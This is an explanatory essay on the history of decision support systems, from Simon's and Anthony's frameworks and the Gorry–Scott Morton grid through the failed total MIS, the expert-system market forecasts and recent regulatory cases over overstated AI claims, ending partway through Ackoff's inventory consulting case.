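# What the decision support systems era teaches about delegating judgment to machines

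## What is the difference between automating a decision and supporting one?

Automating a decision means letting the machine's output take effect by itself. For example, a program finds that stock is low, works out how much to buy, and sends the order to the supplier. Supporting a decision means giving the output to a person, who may follow it, change it or ignore it. A decision support system (DSS) is an interactive computer system that supplies data, models or advice to the person making the decision. Researchers at American business schools developed the idea around 1970 as an alternative to automation. From the late 1950s to the 1990s, management scientists and information-systems researchers argued over whether companies should automate decisions or support them, and built thousands of systems.

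### From payroll to AI agents

Businesses first used computers in 1954, according to a letter from Gordon Davis, an information-systems professor, that Power reprints in *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*. The early machines did clerical arithmetic such as payroll. From about 1955 companies also used them for management science, or operations research, the use of mathematical models to find good decisions in organisations. In their 1966 essay *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, Klahr and Leavitt report that programs had taken over some or all of the work in areas such as inventory control and production scheduling, where people had used judgment or had not done the task at all, but that top managers' jobs had barely changed.

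In the mid-1960s, more powerful mainframes such as IBM's System/360 made management information systems (MIS) affordable for large companies to build. An MIS reports on an organisation's operations to its managers, and promoters at the time often promised a single system covering the whole firm. *A Critical Analysis of Decision Support Systems Research* (Arnott and Pervan, 2005) judges that few of these systems succeeded. The printed reports were typically several dozen pages long and contained little that a manager could use.

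By then people could use computers at terminals and get answers while they waited. In 1966 and 1967 Michael Scott Morton, a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, had marketing and production managers use a 21-inch screen and a light pen to plan the output of laundry equipment. A modem linked the screen to a pair of Univac computers. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971) set out the argument on which the new field built. The working paper of February 1971 used the term "management decision systems", and the name "decision support systems" first appeared in the version published later that year. From the mid-1980s, personal computers and spreadsheets brought such systems to every level of management.

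Artificial intelligence researchers were meanwhile bringing expert systems into business. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to reach a recommendation or decision. Konsynski, Stohr and McGee (1992), in *A Review and Critique of DSS*, distinguished expert systems from DSS by what their builders aim for. In their view, an expert system succeeds most fully when it replaces the human decision maker, and its builders settle for less only because the problem is too hard. DSS builders intend from the start to keep the human decision maker.

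Academic publication on DSS peaked in 1994, but AI agents have brought back the choice between replacing the decision maker and helping them. An AI agent uses an AI model and software tools to plan and carry out a task in several steps. A company can let an agent send a purchase order on its own, or have it draft one for an employee to approve.

### Simon's decisions and Anthony's levels

The terms for discussing this choice came largely from Herbert Simon, a political scientist, economist and co-founder of artificial intelligence. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon called a decision programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and routine and has a definite procedure. A decision is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and consequential. It may lack a ready method because the problem is new, hard to define, or important enough to deserve custom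 treatment. Simon meant these as the ends of a continuum, with most decisions in between.

Work can be "programmed" without a computer. Klahr and Leavitt give the example of a large manufacturer's payroll before computers existed. The company specified the steps, assigned each one to particular clerks and fixed the order of work, so the whole department was following a program. To avoid confusion with computing, Gorry and Scott Morton replaced Simon's words with "structured" and "unstructured", which describe the problem without implying a machine.

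Simon also divided decision-making into phases. In the intelligence phase (a term he borrowed from the military), a person searches the surroundings for conditions that call for a decision. In the design phase, the person invents and analyses possible courses of action, and in the choice phase, selects one. The phases do not always run in order. Someone designing a solution may find that facts are missing and go back to look for them, and any subproblem can need all three phases of its own. The division is useful because a computer may be able to take over one phase but help little with another.

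Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School sorted the same activity by its purpose. Anthony (1964), in *Framework for Analysis*, distinguished three levels:

- **Strategic planning** is deciding on changes in the organisation's objectives, in the resources it will use to reach them, and in the policies that govern those resources. Building or selling a factory belongs here.
- **Management control** is making sure that managers obtain and use resources effectively and efficiently in pursuit of those objectives. The yearly budget is the typical case.
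- **Technical control**, which Anthony renamed operational control in a book of 1965, is the efficient running of specific tasks, such as scheduling production or keeping parts in stock.

Anthony thought psychology dominates the middle level, because a budget works only if it moves people to act. He used a company's legal department to show why formulas fail there. Nobody can measure how much legal service the department produces or calculate how much it should produce, so two managers who disagree about its budget have no objective way to settle the matter. With inventory, by contrast, "reasonable men will agree" once they have the figures.

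The levels also call for different information. Strategic planners occasionally need broad, roughly accurate summaries, with much of the information coming from outside the company. A stockroom manager constantly needs exact, detailed, internal figures. Gorry and Scott Morton concluded that a single system built from operating records would rarely serve senior managers well, however well it summarized them. *An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework* tested some of this in a laboratory study of MBA students and found firm support for the predicted differences in information needs. How well the students could distinguish the components of information depended partly on their cognitive style and on how the information was presented. The study offers no evidence that companies planning with the framework made better decisions.

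### The grid

Gorry and Scott Morton laid Simon's distinction across Anthony's levels. The result was a grid with a dividing line between structured decisions above and unstructured ones below. These are examples that they gave:

| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Reordering high-volume parts | Analysing departures from budgeted costs | Choosing an oil company's mix of tankers and pipelines |
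| **Unstructured** | Scheduling jobs on machines in a workshop | Preparing the budget | Buying another company |

Semi-structured decisions, in which one or two of Simon's phases are unstructured, fall between the rows. Gorry and Scott Morton thought interactive terminals had the greatest potential for these decisions.

The two axes are easy to confuse, because high-level decisions tend to be unstructured and low-level ones structured. Anthony's 1964 article nearly merges them. It defines technical control as covering activities for which someone can roughly determine the best mix of inputs and outputs, so an unstructured task at the bottom level is almost a contradiction. Gorry and Scott Morton separated the two axes, and their corner cases show that a decision's importance is a poor guide to whether a machine can make it. The tanker fleet is a strategic matter involving very large sums,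 yet its economics are clear enough for a simulation model to largely determine the answer. Workshop scheduling is a daily chore, but in 1971 they knew of no good automatic method for it.

### A structured decision in full

Reordering a part shows what it takes for every phase of a decision to be structured. Suppose a company sells 1,200 units of the part a year at a steady rate. Each order costs $50 to place, whatever its size, and keeping one unit in stock for a year costs $3. Placing smaller, more frequent orders raises the yearly ordering cost but lowers the cost of keeping stock.

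Write D for yearly demand, S for the cost of an order, H for the yearly cost of holding a unit and Q for the size of each order. The company places D/Q orders a year, which cost DS/Q. Stock falls evenly from Q to zero between deliveries, so it averages Q/2 and costs QH/2 to hold. The total is

C(Q) = DS/Q + QH/2

The cost is lowest where the slope of this curve is zero, that is, where −DS/Q² + H/2 = 0. Solving for Q gives the economic order quantity:

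Q = √(2DS/H) = √(2 × 1,200 × 50 / 3) = √40,000 = 200

If the company orders 200 units at a time, it spends $300 a year placing six orders and $300 holding an average of 100 units, for a total of $600. Ordering either 100 or 400 units at a time would cost $750.

The company must also know when to order. It sells 4 units a day over 300 working days a year. If delivery takes 10 days, it will sell 40 units while it waits, so it should reorder when stock falls to 40.

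A computer can carry out all three of Simon's phases here. In the intelligence phase, it compares the stock record with 40 after each sale. In the design phase, it puts the latest figures into the formula. The choice is then automatic because only one quantity minimises the cost, and the program can issue the order. None of this needs advanced computing. Ford W. Harris published the formula in a 1913 paper, and IBM's 1962 manual *IMPACT Inventory Management Program and Control Techniques* explained lot sizes, order points and safety stocks to the company's customers. Anthony thought that whether a computer or a person should apply such rules was mainly a question of cost.

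People still have to set up the rule and monitor it. Someone decided that the aim was the lowest total cost, estimated the $50 and the $3, and chose which parts the formula applies to. Someone also has to notice when it stops applying. *Economic Order Quantity (EOQ) Model*, a textbook treatment, assumes that demand and delivery time are constant and known. If the supplier begins to take 15 days and nobody changes the reorder point, the program will still reorder at 40 units. The shelf will then be empty for the last five days of the wait, and the company cannot fill orders for 20 units. Anthony expected managers to stay out of routine cases but wanted them to watch for changes in the conditions a technique depends on.

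### Where there is no formula

Buying another company is hard to automate in every phase. Nothing equivalent to a low stock level triggers the decision, so executives have to notice an opportunity or decide that the firm has a weakness a purchase might fix. They then have to come up with the alternatives, which include different targets, prices and ways of raising the money, as well as doing nothing. To choose among them, they have to weigh profit against risk, control and the firm's future direction, and they may disagree about how much each matters. Strategic choices like this also seldom repeat, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether the executives chose well, whereas a reorder rule is tested again every few weeks.

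Scott Morton reported in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems* (1978) that several firms used interactive models to see how a possible acquisition would affect the buyer's finances. Westinghouse and others claimed the models were very valuable, but the details were confidential, so outsiders could not check. Such a model does the arithmetic of the design phase. An executive enters a price and a loan, sees the projected accounts, and then tries another combination. People still have to find the target and decide whether the purchase is wise.

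Scott Morton used chess to show how a person and a machine might share one task. Programs of the 1970s could not seriously challenge a good player, so he suggested building one to assist the player instead. In the opening, it would look up great moves of the past. In the middle game, where programs were weakest, it would point out obvious moves and pitfalls and answer the player's "what if" questions. In the endgame, it could take over and search every line of play. The system would automate the endgame and support the player in the rest of the game, and a business system can divide up a decision in the same way.

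Support also comes in degrees. Steven Alter, who studied working systems for a doctorate at MIT, sorted them into seven types by how directly their output could determine the decision. At one end are "file drawer" systems, which let a manager look up a single item of data. Towards the other end are optimisation models, which calculate a best answer, and suggestion models, which propose a specific decision for a fairly structured task. At that end, whether a system supports or automates a decision depends more on what happens to its output than on the software. The reorder program supports the decision if it prints "200" for a buyer to approve, but automates it if it uses the same formula and figures to send the order itself. If the buyer approves every printout without reading it, the decision is only nominally the buyer's.

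### The moving line

Gorry and Scott Morton argued that as people come to understand a decision, it moves across the line on their grid from the unstructured side to the structured one, and managers can leave it to a system. Their main example was inventory reordering, which in many companies had been the job of a well-paid middle manager whose skill could visibly affect profits. By 1971, they wrote, the order-quantity formula did better on average than most people did for standard items, though they gave no data for that comparison. Anthony had noticed the same shift seven years earlier, when factories were using linear programming to derive schedules that a foreman had once set by intuition, and companies were starting to use formulas to help plan salesmen's calls.

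Understanding seems to have been only part of the cause, since managers were still making reordering decisions themselves decades after Harris published the formula in 1913. Cheap computing probably mattered as much, because a firm with thousands of parts needs to repeat the calculation constantly. Computing power also mattered in chess, where IBM's Deep Blue relied heavily on searching faster than any person could when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

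Building a support system can move the line between structured and unstructured decisions. To help a manager with an unstructured decision, an analyst has to draw out the manager's unspoken way of reaching it and write it down as a model. Parts of the model may then turn out to be regular enough to automate. For this reason, Gorry and Scott Morton expected decisions to keep moving across the line, or at least into the semi-structured area. A system that a company installs to help managers with a task may therefore be an early step towards doing the task without them.

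They denied that this threatened managers' jobs, arguing that the supply of problems was infinite and that "for every one we solve there are ten" more waiting. They were confident, but had no study of what had happened to the middle managers who used to reorder the parts. They also assumed that people freed by a system from one decision have the skill, and their employer's permission, to take up a harder one.

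## What was promised, who promised it, and did it come true?

In 1958, two business professors predicted that computers would take over most of middle management's decisions by the 1980s. Gorry and Scott Morton contradicted that forecast in 1971, when they told managers that they would never run out of problems. Other experts promised that computers would exercise judgment, or that one system would keep every manager in a company informed. In the 1980s, analysts expected expert systems to become a large industry.

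Some promises were about what a system could do, such as diagnose a fault. Others were about what an organisation would gain from it, such as lower costs or fewer managers. The two kinds need to be judged separately, because a program can work exactly as its builders said and still leave the company's costs and staffing largely unchanged.

### Judgment and intuition

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, a researcher at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, and it appeared in print as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They argued that operations research had helped with decisions that reduce to routine calculation, such as how many parts to reorder, but had made no comparable progress on decisions that depend on judgment.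 They predicted that computers and mathematics would soon reach "the very core of managerial activity", by which they meant judgment, intuition and making complex decisions.

Newell and Simon's confidence came from heuristic programs. When a problem has too many possible answers to check, a heuristic program makes good but fallible guesses about which ones are worth examining. Newell and Simon had already used the method to prove theorems in logic. In a chapter on Simon, Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the address described "machines that think, that learn, and that create" and drew heavy criticism from psychologists and mathematicians. Newell and Simon also predicted in it that within ten years, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them, and a computer would be world chess champion. The chess forecast took 40 years to come true.

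The forecast about management had no deadline, which makes it harder to score. In 1966, Klahr and Leavitt found heuristic programs in universities but saw little sign of them in industry. They reprinted the 1958 passage to show how little had changed, since their own predictions were so similar. They called the years between a plateau, then predicted that heuristic programs would take off "in a few years". The forecast failed for the managers who first heard it. It has held up much better as a claim about what computers would eventually be able to do, since AI agents now handle many tasks that people in 1957 would have said required judgment.

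### The end of middle management

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler of the University of Chicago put a date on their 1958 forecast about managers, in a *Harvard Business Review* article called "Management in the 1980s". According to the historian Thomas Haigh, they argued that computers, operations research and simulation, which they together named "information technology", would automate middle managers' decisions and eliminate most of those managers. Researchers and "programmers" would join the top ranks, where managers would adjust decision-making systems instead of making individual decisions. Leavitt and Whisler compared the resulting company to a football balanced on a pyramid. They regarded delegation, which large firms had been adopting throughout the 1950s, as an unfortunate necessity that computers would end.

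Leavitt (1963) soon made a milder forecast in *The Manager Of Tomorrow*. He told an audience of training directors that over the next 10 or 15 years managers would have to become "eggheads" who analysed more and guessed less, because once a tool could solve a problem systematically nobody would have an excuse for solving it by intuition. They would also find out sooner whether a decision had been right, and so learn faster. He expected companies to recruit people with advanced degrees in analysis and added, "immodestly" as he put it, that his own school, Carnegie Tech, was leading the way in producing them. By 1966 he and Klahr were conceding that "certainly middle line managers have not been swept away", though they pointed out that the 1980s were still to come.

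The management writer Peter Drucker observed that middle management began a 20-year boom just as experts were announcing its end. "Very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely," he wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*. The boom rules out a quick collapse, but it does not show that computers created management jobs. American companies were growing, merging and adding divisions in those years, and would probably have hired more managers anyway.

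By the late 1980s many companies were cutting managers, and Drucker had changed his forecast. In 1988 he expected the United States to lose more than 60% of its middle managers within a decade, according to *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993). The paper also cites a 1988 estimate that information technology had already removed almost a third of American middle-management jobs, about two million. Other researchers attributed the cuts to recession, foreign competition and a fashion for flatter organisations.

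Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed 16 studies of how computers affected middle management. Seven pointed to fewer middle managers and nine to more, although only half of the 16 had looked directly at the number of managers. The rest examined related changes, such as who held the authority to decide. Whisler, one of the two original forecasters, found that computerisation reduced the number of management levels in 19 insurance companies. A study of the whole American economy from 1975 to 1985 found that industries investing more in information technology went on to employ fewer managers. By contrast, a shoe manufacturer that computerised its merchandising and production planning cut its clerical staff by 17% and increased its managerial staff by more than 22%. A survey of 254 city, county and state governments found that automation came with more levels of management.

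To explain the conflict, Pinsonneault and Kraemer looked at who controlled the computers. Top managers who control computing tend to use it to save on salaries, and to stop depending on subordinates who can withhold or slant information. Middle managers who control it tend to use it to enlarge their departments, since their pay and status depend on how many people they manage. The nature of the work matters too. Where a company makes its decisions at the top, middle managers mostly pass information up and down, and a computer can do much of that. Where it delegates decisions, more of their work is unstructured. Putting the two together gives four predictions:

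| | Top managers control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company decides at the top** | Large fall in middle managers | Small rise |
| **Company delegates decisions** | Small fall | Large rise |

The scheme is plausible, but Pinsonneault and Kraemer built it to fit the studies they had just reviewed. They tested it on only one new case, a natural gas distributor they chose because it was highly centralised, and the number of middle managers there did fall. But the government had deregulated the gas industry in 1986 and the company's profits had dropped, so it had another strong reason to cut staff. Almost none of the studies they reviewed defined "middle manager" clearly. They thought the evidence for an increase was somewhat stronger, but would not commit themselves.

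Leavitt and Whisler were therefore roughly right about some centralised companies and wrong about companies in general. They expected the technology to cause the loss of managers, but that loss seems to have depended heavily on who controlled the technology.

### The total system

In the 1960s the grandest promise was the "totally integrated" management information system. Charles Stein, a consultant, presented the idea in 1959 at a small American Management Association conference. He described a computerised tool that would meet all the information needs of managers at every level and tie together every other system in the firm. Its mathematical models would immediately show how any department's decision would affect the whole company's profits. Promoters thought this would end office politics. By 1961 John Haslett of Shell Oil was announcing that his company was "on the threshold" of having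 such a system.

According to Haigh, the people who most wanted this to be true were the "systems men", corporate staff who designed forms, wrote procedure manuals and tried to make office work more efficient. They saw themselves as general experts in management, but few executives agreed. In 1959 their professional association surveyed members in 1,100 companies and found that fewer than a third supervised five or more people. Most worked in the accounting department. A system covering the whole firm would need someone with the authority to cross departmental boundaries and report to the company president, and the systems men wanted that role.

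Computer makers stood to sell larger machines, along with terminals and disk storage. The total system also gave them a new way to justify computers to customers, who were finding it hard to save money by replacing cheap clerks with million-dollar machines and expensive programmers. An MIS was supposed to improve the general quality of management, a benefit nobody could measure. The head of MIS at General Electric argued that if a company could justify a system by its cost savings, it wasn't an MIS.

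Senior consultants from McKinsey and systems managers from Lockheed and DuPont sat in the working group that developed the concept of management information systems (MIS). MIS gave business schools a new subject, which had its own courses, departments, professors and textbooks by the early 1970s.

The people making the promise had something to sell, which doesn't make it false but did affect how they treated bad news. A 1963 McKinsey study found that two-thirds of large companies were not saving money with their computers. McKinsey blamed poor management and recommended using computers for managerial work instead of clerical work. Many articles then cited the disappointing results as a reason to build something more ambitious.

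The promoters did have one real success. American Airlines and IBM had built SABRE, a system that let travel agents check flights and make reservations directly on a central computer. It also produced some information for managers. But a reservation clerk needs to know immediately whether a seat is free, and a senior executive rarely needs anything that fast. Most people who cited SABRE to argue for giving executives instant information ignored this difference.

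Haigh found no record of any major company completing a fully integrated MIS in the 1960s, or even the 1970s. Designers had planned to ask each manager, from the president down, what information he needed. But managers were bad at answering, and by the time anyone could have built a system from their answers, the business would have changed. The programs also shared files, so a small change to one file's format could disable every other program that used it. The computers were also far too weak. When the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton surveyed 33 manufacturers in 1966, every firm was working on objectives for an eventual total system, but none had made connecting its programs an immediate goal.

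Few companies announced that they had failed to build a management information system (MIS). Instead, they gave the name to smaller systems. RCA applied it to a spare-parts inventory system that periodically printed accounting reports. Because the final system was supposed to include everything, a company could call almost any program "phase I" of it. Others began to describe an MIS as a reservoir of data from which managers could fetch whatever they wanted. This description dropped the hardest part of the original promise, which was to work out what each manager needed and deliver it. Eventually business schools used the term for any corporate use of computers, and firms gave it to departments that mostly did routine administrative work. Members of the Society for Management Information Systems, a professional body formed in 1968, never agreed on what an MIS was.

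By 1968 McKinsey was dismissing "so-called total management information systems", an idea its own consultants had helped develop, as something that had beguiled computer theorists. The next year one of its consultants endorsed John Dearden, a financial controls expert who had been almost alone in publicly attacking the idea in the mid-1960s. Dearden argued that finance and marketing needed such different information that no general system could serve both. He accepted that computers could usefully connect production, distribution and ordering, and that was about all that companies achieved at the time.

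The forecast of a total system in the 1960s was completely wrong. Parts of such a system arrived about 30 years late, in the 1990s, when companies spent heavily on software packages linking finance, personnel, sales and logistics, and on "data warehouses" that managers could search.

### The expert-system market

By the mid-1980s computer companies were again promising to automate decisions, this time with expert systems. In Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, IBM's Herbert Schorr said that the first wave of the information revolution had automated data processing and "the second wave will automate decision making". The chemical company Du Pont was using 200 such systems and expected to have 2,000 by 1990. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer who had helped found two companies in the field, told the magazine that every system he and his co-authors had looked at had raised productivity more than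 tenfold. But they were collecting success stories for a book, so their sample left out the failures.

Some individual results were impressive. IBM spent about $100,000 on an initial system to diagnose faults in disk drives during final testing, and Time put the savings at $12 million a year. That is good evidence about one program doing a narrow job, but market analysts were forecasting how much companies in general would pay for such programs.

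INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), a report for marketing executives and planners in the computer services industry, forecast that spending on AI software and services would grow by 50% a year, from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990. Expert-system applications would account for $455 million of the 1990 figure. INPUT had interviewed companies that sold AI and read press and government reports. The forecast appeared in a section titled "A.I. market exploding", but INPUT also warned that customers were confused about what AI was, that a package could cost $80,000 plus $30,000 for a workstation to run it, and that too few people were trained to turn a specialist's knowledge into rules.

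A bigger number became famous afterwards. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, a survey of what became of the first commercial systems, writes that a predicted $4 billion market proved "smaller by an order of magnitude", which would put the real one somewhere around $400 million. The abstract does not identify the prediction. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reproduces a 1985 projection that comes to about the right total, and it covers much more than expert systems:

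| Market, in $ millions | 1985 | 1990 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| AI computers | 364 | 1,570 |
| Visual recognition | 168 | 840 |
| Expert systems | 74 | 810 |
| Natural language | 59 | 650 |
| Voice recognition | 33 | 270 |
| AI languages | 21 | 105 |
| **Total, without government contracts** | **719** | **4,245** |

If this was the prediction, expert systems made up $810 million of it, less than a fifth. A market of $400 million would have been about half the amount forecast for them, a miss that is bad but not unusual. The largest item was computers built specially for AI, and that business shrank quickly once customers found they could run the software on ordinary workstations.

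Nobody seems to have measured the actual market well. The best contemporary estimate comes from a trade newsletter, in Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990). It covers the software tools that companies bought to build expert systems, and the newsletter's editor, Paul Harmon, admitted that the method was "less than scientific". A year earlier, the newsletter had forecast American sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools in 1989. It now estimated that about 4,500 had been sold, worth $30 million. For mainframe tools, it had forecast 400 sales and now estimated 237, worth $22 million. Together these come to $52 million, while the 1985 projection for expert systems in 1989 was $570 million. The comparison is loose, because the newsletter's figures leave out cheap tools for personal computers, finished applications, consulting, and the wages of staff who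 built systems in-house. Despite missing its forecasts for 1989, the newsletter still told readers that 1990 would be a good year for well-placed vendors and that 1991 and 1992 would be better.

Analysts also struggled to establish how many systems were actually in use. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an extract from a market report by the research firm Ovum, found that as late as mid-1987 banks' "operational" systems often proved to be still on trial. In 1988 Ovum contacted 29 leading banks and found working systems in 19. It reported heavy losses among suppliers and wrote that overselling had put many customers off AI altogether, but it forecast growth of more than 30% a year well into the 1990s.

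That growth did not come. Gaines reported that by 2000 most of the firms on a well-known list of expert-system products no longer existed. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) is the transcript of a 2018 meeting where some of their founders and observers discussed why. Brad Allen of Inference, one of the main suppliers, recalled that his company was earning a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product. He now thought this had been an illusion, because the federal government was spending heavily on the field and the other buyers were early adopters trying it out. After that, customers either decided that the tools cost too much or built their own systems. Others at the meeting blamed hard-to-use tools, the labour of extracting knowledge from specialists, or second-rate chief executives. Harmon thought there had never been enough demand for the large systems that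 suppliers wanted to sell.

The methods of expert systems outlived the expert systems industry. Gaines describes how database and business software absorbed them, often under the name "business rules", after which people stopped calling them AI. In 1988, pessimists had predicted that expert systems would end up as little more than an optional extra in conventional programming, a view that Johnson and colleagues described and rejected. The pessimists were closer to the truth about the market, although Gaines regards the absorption as an achievement.

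### Claims for AI since 2025

American regulators have brought a series of cases over exaggerated AI claims, and in several the seller overstated how much work the machine did by itself. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated human order-taking, but according to the SEC, the vast majority of orders still needed human intervention.

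Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had said that nate's AI completed purchases on other companies' websites without human help, except in unusual cases. Such a system would have been an early AI agent. Prosecutors alleged that its automation rate was effectively zero and that overseas workers were entering the orders by hand.

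The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against companies over claims about the accuracy and skill of their AI products. Workado advertised a tool that could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy, but the FTC said in April 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's complaint alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's, and the final order in February 2025 required it to pay $193,000.

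In August 2025 the FTC filed a case against Air AI over promises that were closer to those of the 1960s, because they concerned what the customer would gain. Air AI sold small businesses a conversational system that it said could replace their sales and customer-service staff. The FTC alleged that the company also made deceptive claims about how much customers would earn, and that some lost as much as $250,000.

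These cases show that some sellers overclaim, but not how many, because regulators choose which companies to pursue, and the ones here were small. Much of the marketing also dates from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents became as capable as they are now.

Recent forecasts for the field as a whole have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating progress. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. It reached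 94% by September.

Todd also scored a revenue forecast, which can be compared with 1985. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Government money and curious early adopters can't easily explain that much demand, so the expert-system market is a poor guide to how much customers will spend on AI.

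However, revenue measures what customers pay, and they can pay for a system long before they gain from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of the companies surveyed said AI had had some effect on their operating profit. That was the same share as before, even though the systems had improved a great deal in the meantime.

A flat share could hide growing benefits among the companies that already had some, or it could reflect delay. The study of the American economy from 1975 to 1985 in Pinsonneault and Kraemer's review found that investments in information technology took up to five years to have their full effect, and few companies have used capable AI agents for nearly that long.

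## Why did critics want managers supported and not replaced?

Herbert Simon believed that computers would eventually make unstructured decisions as well as structured ones, because he thought all human problem-solving consisted of simple steps that a program could copy. Most critics in the 1960s and 1970s objected to the systems that companies were installing and did not try to refute Simon. Managers often could not understand these systems, did not use them, or could not check them.

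### Simon's case for automation

Companies had traditionally handled unstructured decisions by choosing capable executives and relying on their judgment. In *The New Science of Management Decision*, Simon (1960) proposed heuristic programs as an alternative.

His confidence came from work with Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw. They had asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems, then written a program, the General Problem Solver, that worked in a similar way. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something blocked the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Their everyday example was a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car needs a new battery, which a garage sells, so he telephones to tell the garage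 he needs one. A computer could carry out each of these steps, even though he seems to be using common sense.

Simon concluded that judgment required nothing more. On this view, a decision is unstructured only because nobody has yet worked out how people make it. In another 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", he predicted that in much less than 25 years computers would be technically able to do any job in an organisation. He still expected companies to employ people for the work in which they compared best with machines.

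The General Problem Solver was weak evidence for such a broad claim. It worked on puzzles and proofs, which have an exact goal and a short list of permitted moves, while executives deciding whether to buy a company have neither. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg began to question Simon's view of intuition in his *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (1977).

*From Decision Support to Decision Automation* (Bucklin, Lehmann and Little, 1998) made a case for automation that does not depend on copying human thought. It argued that a model will often outperform a manager on repetitive decisions if both have the same information. Managers overlook data, misjudge probabilities and overreact to random events. They are also inconsistent, so a model of how a manager decides, which applies the same rule every time, will generally predict new cases better than the manager does. Managers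 also face too many decisions. At Ocean Spray, a cranberry company, they were responsible for 15,914 items in 429 areas, or up to 6.8 million combinations to price and promote.

### Ackoff's five assumptions

*Management Misinformation Systems* (Ackoff, 1967), by an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, is the best-known attack on management information systems. Ackoff wrote that companies had put few computerised systems into operation, and that most of those he had seen were disappointing and some were outright failures. He blamed five assumptions that designers usually left unstated.

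Ackoff thought managers suffered more from too much irrelevant information than from too little relevant information, which designers assumed was their main problem. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages circulating among managers, and he wanted systems to filter and condense information. In one experiment, he and his colleagues took eight operations research articles, four that experts rated above average and four they rated below. Writers cut each article to two-thirds and to one-third of its length, only by deleting words, and wrote a short abstract. Graduate students who had read one of the versions took a test set by the article's author. On the better articles, students who had read the one-third version did about as well as those who had read the full text, and only the students given the abstract did worse. On the weaker articles, the students given the abstract did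 best. Only two students read each version of each article, and Ackoff admitted that the sample was too small for general conclusions.

Designers also asked managers what information they wanted and assumed that the managers needed it. Ackoff argued that people can specify what they need only if they have a good model of the decision. Without one, they ask for everything to be safe. For example, marketing managers at an oil company named almost 70 variables that might affect sales at a new service station. Researchers added about half that number again, found that about 35 were statistically significant, and built a forecasting equation from them. An operations research team then made better forecasts from traffic flow alone. The team later explained sales by how much time customers thought they would lose by stopping.

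The third assumption was that managers who have the right information will decide well. Ackoff argued that most management problems have too many possible answers for that, and that untrained intuition handles probability badly. His example was the chance that two of 25 people share a birthday. It is about 57%, far higher than most people guess, because 25 people form 300 pairs. Where managers could not use information well, he wanted the system to give them either a rule for deciding or feedback on their results. This part of the critique supports Simon's side, because it favors letting a machine do the calculation.

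Ackoff used the example of a department store to dispute designers' expectation that better communication between departments would improve a company's performance. The store judged its merchandising manager on gross sales and its purchasing manager on how quickly stock sold. The merchandising manager set prices and asked for enough stock to meet the most optimistic forecast. The purchasing manager knew this and bought only enough for expected sales.

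Suppose the optimistic forecast is always 25% above expected sales. If expected sales are 100 units, merchandising asks for 125 and purchasing buys 100. On learning this, merchandising raises the price until its optimistic forecast is 100. Expected sales at that price are 80, so purchasing buys 80, and in the next round it buys 64. If this continued, the store would end up buying and selling nothing. Ackoff, who said he was caricaturing a real case, reported that the company prevented this by forbidding the two departments to communicate. The underlying fault was in how the store measured its managers, and more information made the effects worse.

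Finally, designers assumed that managers needed to know how to use a system but not how it worked. Ackoff thought this left managers unable to evaluate the system, and often afraid to try in case they showed their ignorance. Control of part of the company then passed to the system's designers and operators, who seldom knew how to manage.

### The inventory case

Ackoff supported this last point with a case from his own consulting. The chairman of a medium-sized company asked for his help with a request from one of its larger divisions. About a year earlier, the division had spent about $2 million on equipment for a computerised production and inventory control system. It now wanted to replace the equipment with a new model costing several times as much, and had sent a long justification that the chairman admitted he was not competent to judge.

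Ackoff went to the division and sat through a detailed briefing. The system was large but fairly simple. It had a reorder point and a maximum stock level for each part. The computer tracked stock, ordered parts itself and printed many reports. Ackoff asked whether many parts had been above their new maximum when the system was installed. Many had, so he asked for a list of about 30 of them and some graph paper.

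With the designer's help, Ackoff used old daily reports to plot the stock of the first part on the list. The computer had reordered it as soon as stock came down to the maximum. The designer said Ackoff had been lucky to find one of the system's few errors. As they continued plotting, they saw that the computer had kept reordering too early, so stock had never fallen much below the maximum. The program was mistakenly using the maximum stock level as the reorder point for more than half of the parts on the list.

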